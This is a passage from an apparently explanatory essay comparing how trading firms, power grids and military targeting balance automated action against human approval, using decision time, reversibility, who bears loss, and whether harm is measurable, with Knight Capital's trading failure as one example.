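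| Cut off customers to save a grid | Under a second to seconds | Yes, usually within the hour | Customers |
| Reconnect them | Minutes | Partly, since a second failure may follow | Customers |

The time available for a decision explains the choice of mode better than any other factor. When a decision must be made faster than a person can read a request, people set limits in advance instead. This applies to both placing share orders and disconnecting power customers, although the two have little else in common. The time available also explains why a single power company uses several modes.

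But organisations can partly choose how much time people have to decide. Exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too far, which gives people a chance to catch up. An air force has less control over its deadlines, because waiting may give an opponent the advantage. The new targeting guidance uses this argument for more autonomy. If an opponent did the same, each side's speed would leave the other less time for human judgement.

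When there is time for human approval, reversibility explains where it is required. A person decides whether to reconnect customers because a mistake could bring the grid down again, while routine adjustments go ahead without approval. Reversibility is a poor guide when actions happen too quickly for a person to approve them. Firms that trade as fast as Knight did don't ask a person to approve each trade beforehand, even though a bad trade may not be reversible. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks and let the rest stand.

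Who bears the loss explains the least about how each field strikes the balance. Knight had its own money at stake, yet it ignored the warning of a $7.5 million loss. Its trades also changed the prices that others paid. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Such effects on others help to explain why regulators impose duties on trading firms, but they don't explain the military case. People near a target have the most to lose and no say in the decision. That ought to mean the strictest human approval, but the new guidance foresees less of it.

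A fourth difference, whether software can measure the harm it has to prevent, partly explains why the three fields strike different balances. Knight's unwanted positions could be measured in dollars and the failing grid's frequency in hertz, so an automatic control could act at a fixed limit in either case without a person. No instrument gives a comparable reading of whether a building is a school or whether an attack is proportionate. Removing the person from a strike decision therefore leaves much weaker safeguards than doing so in a market or on a grid.
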